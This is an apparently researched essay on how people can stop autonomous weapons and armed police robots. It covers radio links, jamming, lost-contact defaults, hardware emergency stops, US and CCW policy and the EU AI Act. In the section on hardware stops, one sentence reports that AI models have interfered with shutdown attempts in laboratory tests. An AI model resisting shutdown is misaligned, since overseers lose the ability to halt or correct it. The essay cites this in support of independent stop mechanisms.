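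A spoken order may also depend on a radio link that the speaker doesn't know about. According to *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026), drone systems that use language models to interpret free speech still rely heavily on remote computers. If the connection to those computers fails, the drone won't act on a guard's order, even if he is standing beside it and shouting clearly.

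### Whose voice counts?

Neither Ameri's system nor Lin's checks who is speaking. Voices are easy to imitate or record, and *DolphinAttack* (2017) showed that voice assistants can accept commands that people can't hear. A spoken password, like the one press reports describe for South Korea's sentry guns, shows only that the speaker knows the word.

The check doesn't have to be equally strict for every order. A machine could require proof of authority before it uses force but accept "stop" from anyone. Similarly, the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that when a machine has several control positions, using one locks out the others, except for the stop controls, which must work at every position. In the warehouse, accepting "stop" from anyone would let the cleaner stop the robot himself, but the robber could stop it too. Police who have surrounded the building can accept that,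 but an army can't, because enemy soldiers would soon learn the word.

### From the console to the motor

When an operator presses a stop button, software turns the press into a digital message and a transmitter sends it. The robot's receiver has to pick the message out of the noise, check that it is complete and genuine, and pass it to the controller that cuts the power. The robot then sends back a confirmation. If no confirmation arrives, the operator can't tell whether the order or the confirmation got lost. She should send the order again, so designers should make sure a second stop order never does anything except stop the machine.

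In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver twice as far away gets a quarter of the power. Walls reduce it further. Two walls that each let through a tenth of the power weaken the signal as much as moving the robot ten times further away in the open. Other transmitters on the same frequencies, such as a nearby wireless network, cause unintended interference.

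Jamming is deliberate interference, and distance usually favours the jammer. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its operator and 1 kilometre from an enemy transmitter of the same power, it receives the enemy's signal 100 times as strongly as the operator's ($10^2$). Directional antennas and changes of frequency reduce this advantage but don't remove it. The operator is further from the jammer than the drone is, so she may still receive the drone's video after it has stopped receiving her orders, and could watch it fly towards a child without being able to stop it.

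Few reliable figures exist on how often radio commands fail in Ukraine, where both armies have reason to keep them secret. But jamming is common enough that both sides use target lock.

### What encryption and authentication guarantee

Encryption prevents outsiders from reading an order. Authentication adds a code that only a device with the right secret key can produce, so the machine can reject forged or altered orders. A good system also rejects old orders that someone has recorded and sent again. Together, these measures make it very hard for an enemy without the key to take over a weapon by radio.

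A valid code shows which console sent the order, but not who was using the console or whether the order was sensible. A code also can't ensure that the order arrives, because a jammer can drown it out without reading or imitating it.

Authentication can block a genuine stop order if the operator's key has expired or nobody has loaded the right one. Missing codes also contributed to the Patriot crew's attack on the Tornado. The aircraft's silence seemed to confirm that it was hostile, but a missing message is weak evidence of intent.

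### What a machine does when contact is lost

The designer has to choose the lost-link behaviour in advance, and every choice is wrong somewhere.

| Behaviour | Where it works well | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ground robot in an empty building | A drone that cuts its motors falls on whoever is below; a robot may block an exit |
| Hold position | Drone over open ground with plenty of battery | The battery runs out, especially if the drone is waiting inside a jammed area |
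| Return | Unarmed machine with a clear route back | It may carry a live warhead back to its own side, or lead the enemy to the operator |
| Continue | Vehicle taking a wounded soldier to surgery | Someone walks up to the target, or surrenders, after contact ends |
| Self-destruct | Over the sea or empty land | Anyone nearby; a brief radio fault could set it off |

If a command fails while a machine is hurting someone, the worst response is for the machine to continue. A bite-and-hold dog does the same when it is out of earshot, and keeps biting. Some designs combine responses. Ukraine says its Operation Spiderweb drones continued after losing their signal and then exploded.

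Designers can avoid part of the problem by treating movement and force separately. A drone may need to keep flying after it loses contact, because falling is dangerous, but it rarely needs to keep its warhead armed. If it disarms the warhead before flying back, it avoids the main danger of both continuing and returning.

Police in New York and Los Angeles have adopted the robot dog Spot, according to Isaacs and colleagues. Its users can combine several responses to a loss of contact. In an example from Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, the robot records the loss after 10 seconds, starts back after 15, cuts its motors after 25 and switches itself off after 60. These delays are reasonable for an unarmed inspection robot that sometimes loses contact behind a wall. But a robot that kept walking at 1.4 metres per second for the first 15 seconds would cover 21 metres, enough to reach the cleaner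 in the earlier example. Users can also choose not to set a policy for lost contact.

### An order to stop or permission to continue

A machine that keeps going until it receives a stop order becomes uncontrolled when the link fails. The alternative is a machine that uses force only while it keeps receiving messages that permit it to continue. If the messages stop for any reason, whether the operator lets go of a button, her battery dies, or a jammer blocks her signal, the machine stops using force without anyone having to get a message through.

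Authentication makes messages very hard to forge, but its main limit is that an enemy can still block them. If a weapon keeps going until it receives a stop order, blocking that order is enough to prevent anyone from stopping it. Requiring renewed permission also makes up for this limit, because the enemy would have to forge messages to keep the weapon going.

Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* explains that Spot's software stop lets the motors have power only while every registered control device keeps checking in. At each check-in, the robot sends a number and the device must send back the matching answer, which shows that its program is still working. For ordinary commands, Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* similarly recommends that software send short-lived commands and keep repeating them, so that the robot stops if the software crashes.

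The protection depends on the time limit, which Spot's users can set as high as 65,530 seconds, or just over 18 hours. Since version 3.3, they can also run the robot without this check. That may suit a factory with other safeguards, but a police force can't assume that a robot requires renewed permission just because it has the feature.

A short limit causes needless stops. Suppose the console sends permission ten times a second and each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, independently of the others (invented figures). If the machine stops after $k$ missing messages in a row, the average number of messages before a needless stop is

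$$\frac{0.1^{-k} - 1}{0.9}$$

| Missing messages before it stops | Time without contact | Distance for a walking robot | Distance for a diving drone | Average time to a needless stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 s | 0.3 m | 10 m | 11 seconds |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 0.4 m | 15 m | Almost 2 minutes |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 0.7 m | 25 m | About 3 hours |

Half a second looks like a good limit for the walking robot. It would stop needlessly about once in three hours and travel less than a metre before detecting a lost link. In practice, losses tend to come in clusters, for example when a robot goes behind a wall, so it would stop more often than this. The diving drone would travel 25 metres in half a second of its three-second dive, and it would still have to respond after that.

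Regular messages from a console also don't prove that anyone is watching, because a tablet can keep sending them while its user is asleep. With a dead-man switch, the permission lasts only while a person holds the control. Under the European Union's regulation, powered machines that someone steers on foot may move only while that person keeps acting on the control. Even a dead-man switch shows only that a hand is on the button, and an operator who has held it through a hundred uneventful approaches may hold it through the next one out of habit.

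Since an enemy could disable such a weapon by jamming it, one compromise is a permission that covers only one target and expires. An operator could allow a drone to attack a specific lorry within the next ten seconds, and if the drone hadn't hit anything by then, its warhead would disarm. This would stop the drone from searching for something else to attack, but wouldn't protect a child who walks up to the lorry after the operator loses contact with the drone.

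Making a system harmless when it loses contact isn't always safe either. If a system that shoots down incoming rockets needed renewed permission to keep operating, an enemy could jam the signal and then fire. It seems better to let such a system continue for a limited time in an area that people have cleared beforehand.

Rules for industrial machines already tend to require renewed permission for a machine to keep running. Under the EU regulation, a remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if it doesn't receive a validation signal within a set time, and an autonomous mobile machine can't operate while its remote supervision function is off. A standard for wireless machine control from the IEC (2017) also covers loss of contact, and a draft revision (IEC, 2025) includes protection against cyberattacks. However, the EU regulation excludes weapons and machines specially designed for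 military or police use, which are the most likely to be used to hurt people deliberately.

### Cables

A copper wire or optical fibre carries orders past walls that would weaken a radio signal. Radio noise can't jam a fibre, so an enemy would have to reach the cable to interfere with it. In the warehouse, a teleoperated robot on a cable could go behind the pallets without losing contact, as long as the cable didn't snag. A drone on a fibre has to carry its cable on a spool and lay it across trees, roads and other people's paths.

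A machine needs a default for a broken cable just as it does for a jammed radio, but a broken cable is easy to detect. Engineers often wire industrial stop buttons so that the machine runs only while current flows through the circuit. Pressing the button or cutting the wire interrupts the current and stops the machine. This works like renewed permission and needs no software.

### A stop outside the software

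Every method described so far, except the simple stop circuit, depends on software that may freeze or contain mistakes. In some laboratory tests, AI models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down. A hardware stop cuts the power by a separate route, so it works whatever the main software is doing.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops on industrial machines, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must work at all times and override every other function. The machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start it again. ISO allows the power to be cut either immediately or after the machine has come to a controlled stop.

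An armed robot would probably need both kinds of stop: an immediate power cut for its weapon and possibly a controlled stop for its legs. Spot drops to the ground if its motors suddenly lose power, and a heavy robot that did the same could fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. Cutting power only to the legs would leave the robot able to shoot from the ground.

ISO also requires designers to make the stop safe enough that nobody has to think about the consequences before pressing it. The warehouse robot can meet this requirement, because stopping it delays the police by only a few minutes. A soldier whose rocket defence has fired at the wrong object will hesitate to press the button, however well it is wired. The next object may be a rocket, and stopping the system might get her colleagues killed.

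Someone also has to reach the button. DroneDeploy's *E-Stop* describes a button at the rear of Spot's body, and Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* shows one in the same place on another four-legged robot. This is convenient for a technician walking behind the robot, but the cleaner, facing its weapon, would have to get past the robot first. Rainbow Robotics also tells users to allow for a stopping distance of up to about a metre on flat ground, and more on slopes, so pressing the button when the robot is half a metre away may be too late.

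A separate radio receiver wired directly to the weapon's power supply would let the guard trigger the hardware stop from a distance. This would work even if the main computer froze, but it would not protect against jamming unless the receiver also cut the power whenever it lost its signal. ISO's standard and the EU regulation both treat emergency stops as a backup for other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

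The following comparison assumes that someone has already noticed the mistake and decided to stop the machine.

| Type of stop | What it guarantees | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken order | Nothing by itself | The machine is within earshot and the software recognises the word | Noise, accents, ambiguous words, other voices |
| Authenticated radio order | Any order the machine accepts came from a device with the right key | A working link and matching keys | Distance, walls, interference or jamming, after which the machine carries on |
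| Renewed radio permission | The machine begins to stop within a set time of losing contact | A short time limit and a person who lets go when something is wrong | Needless stops, or an operator who keeps renewing out of habit |
| Wire or optical fibre | Radio jamming can't block the order | An intact cable that is long enough | The cable snags or breaks, and the machine follows its default |
| Physical button | Power goes off even if the main software has frozen | Someone can reach it safely, and it cuts power to the weapon | Nobody is close enough, or the machine is still moving when it hits someone |

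## What human control do governments require?

No treaty requires an army to be able to stop a weapon that picks its own targets. The law of war applies to these weapons as to any other, but after more than ten years of talks, governments still disagree about whether to add rules for them. Some have written their own policies. The best known is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023.

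### The American directive

The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". American officials correctly point out in its defence that different weapons and settings need different amounts of judgement, but leaving the word undefined makes the standard hard to fail. They also say judgement doesn't require manual control, so a person who has decided how, when, where and why to use a weapon may then let it choose its targets.

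The rules on approval are firmer. A new autonomous weapon, unlike a semi-autonomous one, normally needs the consent of senior officials before development and again before troops receive it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. The definition includes "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves to a target someone has identified.

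A tank-recognising missile counts as semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a particular tank she has identified, but as autonomous if she sends it to circle over an area and attack any tank it finds. By this test, a police dog in the warehouse would be autonomous, because nobody has selected the person it will bite.

The 2012 text also had a rule for lost contact. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle or aircraft lost its link, or the link got worse, it was allowed to attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The Ukrainian drone that hit a building near Borysivka after losing contact would have complied, because its pilot had already locked it onto that building. The rule would have prevented the drone from switching to another target, but wouldn't have required it to break off the approved attack.

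The directive also requires weapons to complete an attack within the time the commander intended, or else end it or get an operator's input before continuing. A weapon with no link to an operator can't get that input, so it should end the attack. This is a useful limit on a drone that might circle for hours. The directive also calls for clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but it doesn't require that every weapon already in flight be able to receive a command to do so.

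Scharre (2023) compared the revised directive with the original and found many minor changes, along with a new working group to support reviews and approvals. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) defined an autonomous weapon as one that can act without further intervention by "a human operator", and a later United States paper has only "an operator". This small change makes no difference because the directive defines an operator as a person, as Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by AWS*. Sari still cites the January 2023 version, and there seems to be no published revision from 2025 or 2026.

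The directive is a department's policy for its own weapons, which the department can rewrite, and it doesn't apply to police.

### From the December draft to the September report

The main international text comes from a group of government experts that meets under the CCW. The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on what its mandate called "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. The 18 December draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures states should use to ensure it.

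New drafts followed in July 2026 and on 3 September. The group adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September, but the formal date is 4 September because the chair, a Dutch ambassador, had stopped the clock to let the talks continue.

| Measure | December 2025 draft | What happened to it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses legal duties and gives due regard to ethics | Chain of command still there on 3 September; ethics cut from the final report |
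| Limits on the operation | Types of target, duration, area and number of engagements; military objects only | "Military objects only" gone by July; number of engagements in dispute in the final week |
| Change of mission | The machine may not significantly change its mission without human intervention | Apparently kept, with some rewording |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | Still in the text on 1 September; not among the reported deletions |

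The third row rests partly on a statement Turkey made on the last day, recorded in a United Nations transcript. Turkey said it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. The limit on mission changes was probably still in place, because Turkey would otherwise have had little need to say this.

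The deactivation measure probably survived in some form in the final report, but the evidence for this is weaker. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from 1 September, listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon among the parts of paragraph 36 worth keeping. Human Rights Watch didn't mention deactivation when it later described what the final report had lost.

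Even the December wording didn't strictly require a remote stop. Because of the "or", a drone with a timer that disarmed it after an hour would have satisfied the clause, even if nobody could call it off sooner. Such a timer is still worth having, but it wouldn't prevent the drone from attacking someone who surrendered after ten minutes. The measures also began with "should", so a state could treat all of them as advice.

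According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The final report no longer refers to the design and development of these weapons, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. States added the last four terms between the December draft and July, and the chair tried to save them on 3 September by explaining what each one required.

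Losing them was probably worse for human control than losing the reference to ethics. Someone who can't recall a weapon controls it mainly by predicting what it will do within the limits she has set, and she can't do that with an unpredictable weapon. According to the chair's summary in a United Nations transcript, the report still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. This overlaps with some of what was lost, but is vaguer.

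The chair removed another paragraph of the December draft a day earlier. It would have had states refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law of war. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had, so he left the paragraph for possible future negotiations (United Nations, 2026).

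The definition of an autonomous weapon survived, and it distinguishes a target from a type of target better than the American definition does. Before the report's adoption, the chair recorded that the experts used "specific group of targets" to mean a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that is given only a category and selects which objects in it to attack still counts as autonomous. A commander therefore can't avoid the label by calling "all military lorries on this road" a specific group.

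### Which word comes first

In the final week, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". According to a machine transcript of the debate (United Nations, 2026), Israel welcomed the change, arguing that the old phrase suggested that a human had to keep controlling the weapon while it operated, whereas people can also exercise judgement when they design it, plan the mission or switch it on. Britain also supported the change, saying that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a weapon may need.

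Pakistan objected that if the text described only the judgement as "human", readers might conclude that the machine can control itself. It said that only people could set the area, the time limit and the target profile. Norway was also very sceptical, but would accept the new word order if the rest of the text made clear what human control meant.

The argument about word order was partly about what people must still be able to do after they activate the weapon. Ireland proposed that people should keep the capacity to put their judgement into effect throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to demand constant human control, which would be impossible for an air-defence system with a few seconds to act. Norway read Ireland's proposal more narrowly, to mean that if the law requires a new judgement because circumstances have changed, someone must be able to apply it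 to the weapon at that point.

Singapore's example suits air defence, but not a weapon like the Harpy NG, which can circle for so long that a judgement made at launch is out of date. Pakistan drew a helpful distinction between care and capacity. A commander who thinks hard before launching a drone he can't recall has acted with care but has no capacity to change the result.

The chair had suggested a compromise under which people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the expected effects that the attack would be lawful. Norway and Pakistan feared that a decision before launch would always count as enough control under this wording. Israel disliked the same words because they might require a human decision for each use.

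The adopted report uses the phrase "control and human judgement", and the chair says it specifies how people exercise them. Turkey put on record that these words create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Norway and Pakistan also said that constant control isn't required, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. The delegations disagreed about whether people must keep some means of changing the outcome after launch.

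They also disagreed about whether the listed measures were compulsory. The ICRC called them a minimum for every autonomous weapon, although the details could vary. Canada didn't regard them as existing or cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted to introduce them with "can include, where appropriate". Under Israel's wording, a state could decide that a deactivation mechanism wasn't appropriate for its weapon and still comply. Norway praised the chair's proposed introduction for making the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Such wording helps diplomats reach agreement, but it would be of little use to an engineer deciding whether to fit a receiver for stop orders.

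### The vote and the two-year extension

In October 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to five to call for states to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. A year earlier, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 156 states in support of a resolution that only asked the CCW's members to finish their list of elements "with a view to future negotiation".

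These votes aren't binding, and the CCW decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal that all the other parties support. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating legally binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties (about 55%).

The CCW's parties held their Review Conference in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November, and gave the experts two years to develop an instrument. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, had asked for one year to negotiate a new protocol. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and that the others settled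 for "develop".

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement". It is some progress, since the new mandate covers an instrument itself and the previous one covered only elements of it. But the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and Austria had warned in September that more deliberation without a clear aim wouldn't resolve anything.

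### Why they disagree about a treaty

The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. The United States bases its argument on the fact that the law of war already applies to every weapon. For years, it also saw no need for the experts to agree on a working definition, but it later acknowledged that without one, delegations were imagining different weapons and therefore different outcomes.

Russia likewise sees no convincing case for new restrictions, and it thinks autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepts that human control is important, but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. A state could still exercise good control under this approach, but no outsider could say that it had too little.

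Nobody disputes that some autonomous weapons are already unlawful. The UN General Assembly has reaffirmed that any weapon that can't comply with the law of war must not be used. But governments apply this principle to their own weapons, mostly in private, and may interpret it differently. Austria argued in September that a common text would prevent a multitude of national interpretations. Opponents can reply that governments may interpret a treaty differently too, and the argument over "control" gives them some support. Still, a fixed limit on area or flight time would leave less room for disagreement than the word "appropriate" does.

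The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes going beyond existing law. It calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which they wouldn't pose a serious risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering fighters. It would also restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but not after they get off. A tank's status rarely changes in this way, so a judgement someone made before launch is more likely to remain correct.

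These two rules would achieve much of what a stop order would, without needing a radio. They would also forbid some attacks that the law of war permits, such as an autonomous strike on soldiers in an open desert with no civilian for miles. So the opponents are right that the ICRC's proposal would change the law. The ICRC replies that such cases don't justify the weapons, because they are too rare, surrender is too hard for a machine to recognise, and armies would also use the weapons elsewhere.

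Treaty supporters add that time is short. Human Rights Watch and its partners want rules before armies depend on these weapons. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the UN human rights office warns that without a ban, autonomous weapons that target people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to obtain. A treaty wouldn't bind criminals, but if armies didn't buy these weapons, there would be fewer to steal or copy.

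### War and policing

The law of war permits soldiers to attack enemy soldiers for being enemy soldiers, even when they are asleep or walking away, but doesn't require it. The exceptions are those who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, whom soldiers may not attack. Shany (2025) argues in *Programmed to Obey* that people's capacity to do more than the law strictly requires is central to how that law regulates warfare. A weapon that attacked everyone it lawfully could would remove this restraint.

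Police may not kill someone because of who he is. The UN's 1990 principles on the use of firearms normally require officers to identify themselves and give a warning, with enough time for the person to respond. The principles allow intentional lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life, so police need to know what the robber in the warehouse is about to do, as well as who he is. Suppose that one in 20 armed suspects is about to shoot someone when police find him (an invented figure). A robot that identified everyone correctly, and shot every armed suspect it found, would kill 19 out of 20 unlawfully.

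Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2016 article that the case against fully autonomous weapons is stronger for police than for armies. Police have a duty to protect the public, and the suspect is a member of it. Human rights law also requires more personal involvement in the decision to use force, because someone has to judge the particular person's conduct at that moment. He added that a machine that decides to kill someone violates that person's dignity as well as threatening their right to life. He concluded that weapons without meaningful human control should have no role in law enforcement.

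The argument from dignity is the most contested. If a frightened officer shoots a suspect by mistake, the suspect might not feel that he was treated with more dignity than if a machine had shot him. But Heyns's other arguments don't depend on dignity. Even a machine that misidentified fewer people than an officer would still have to judge whether force was the last resort.

Heyns accepted some automation. He thought that machines can help people make better decisions if people keep meaningful control, and that the law should then hold those people to a higher standard. This seems right for the operator of a teleoperated robot, who can often safely wait.

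Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would use force arbitrarily because they couldn't interpret the subtle cues that show whether force is necessary, or calm someone down by talking with them. Some police robots already relay a negotiator's voice, but then a person is making much of the judgement. The ICRC, drawing on guidance from the UN human rights office, expects that police use of autonomous weapons against people would probably violate human rights law. That law requires force to be absolutely necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and requires police to take precautions and be accountable for the force they use.

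This problem also arises with less-lethal weapons. Police may use a Taser when nobody's life is at stake, but they still have to judge whether they need to use force at all. An autonomous robot with a Taser, which Sinclair would allow, would have to make that judgement about the cleaner before firing.

A CCW protocol might not help him either, because the convention covers armed conflict, not ordinary crime or riots. Human Rights Watch says the final report narrowed the relevant law from all international law to the law of war alone. The chair's summary refers more broadly to "international law applicable in armed conflict", which Norway took to include human rights law where it applies in war. Neither version covers an arrest in a warehouse. The ICRC's proposed ban would still have some effect on police, because it covers both the development and use of autonomous weapons that target people.

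### A stop button in European law

The European Union's AI Act has a more concrete rule on human oversight than anything in the CCW text. Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
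- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last requirement comes closest to a legal right to a working stop order. But Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly the system must halt or what it should do if the order never arrives. The article's rule on automation bias requires only awareness of the bias, and a general warning had little apparent effect in Holbrook's experiments.

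When a system remotely identifies someone from their face or other biometric features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can treat this requirement as disproportionate and exempt police, border and immigration authorities, which are the most likely to use force after a false match.

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14, which requires a stop button for software that ranks job applicants, therefore doesn't require one for a soldier's drone.

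The Act doesn't exclude police use, but it doesn't treat every police robot as high-risk. Its list of high-risk police systems includes lie detectors and software that assesses evidence or predicts offending, but doesn't mention robots that use force. A robot that recognised the robber's face would probably count as high-risk because it used face recognition, but one that fired at anything shaped like an armed man might not. The EU's machinery rules exclude robots specially designed for police, so it's possible that neither law would require a stop button on the second robot, even though it needs one more than the first.

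The duties for high-risk systems haven't started either. They were due to begin in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in the Act, including those by police, and the later date to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.
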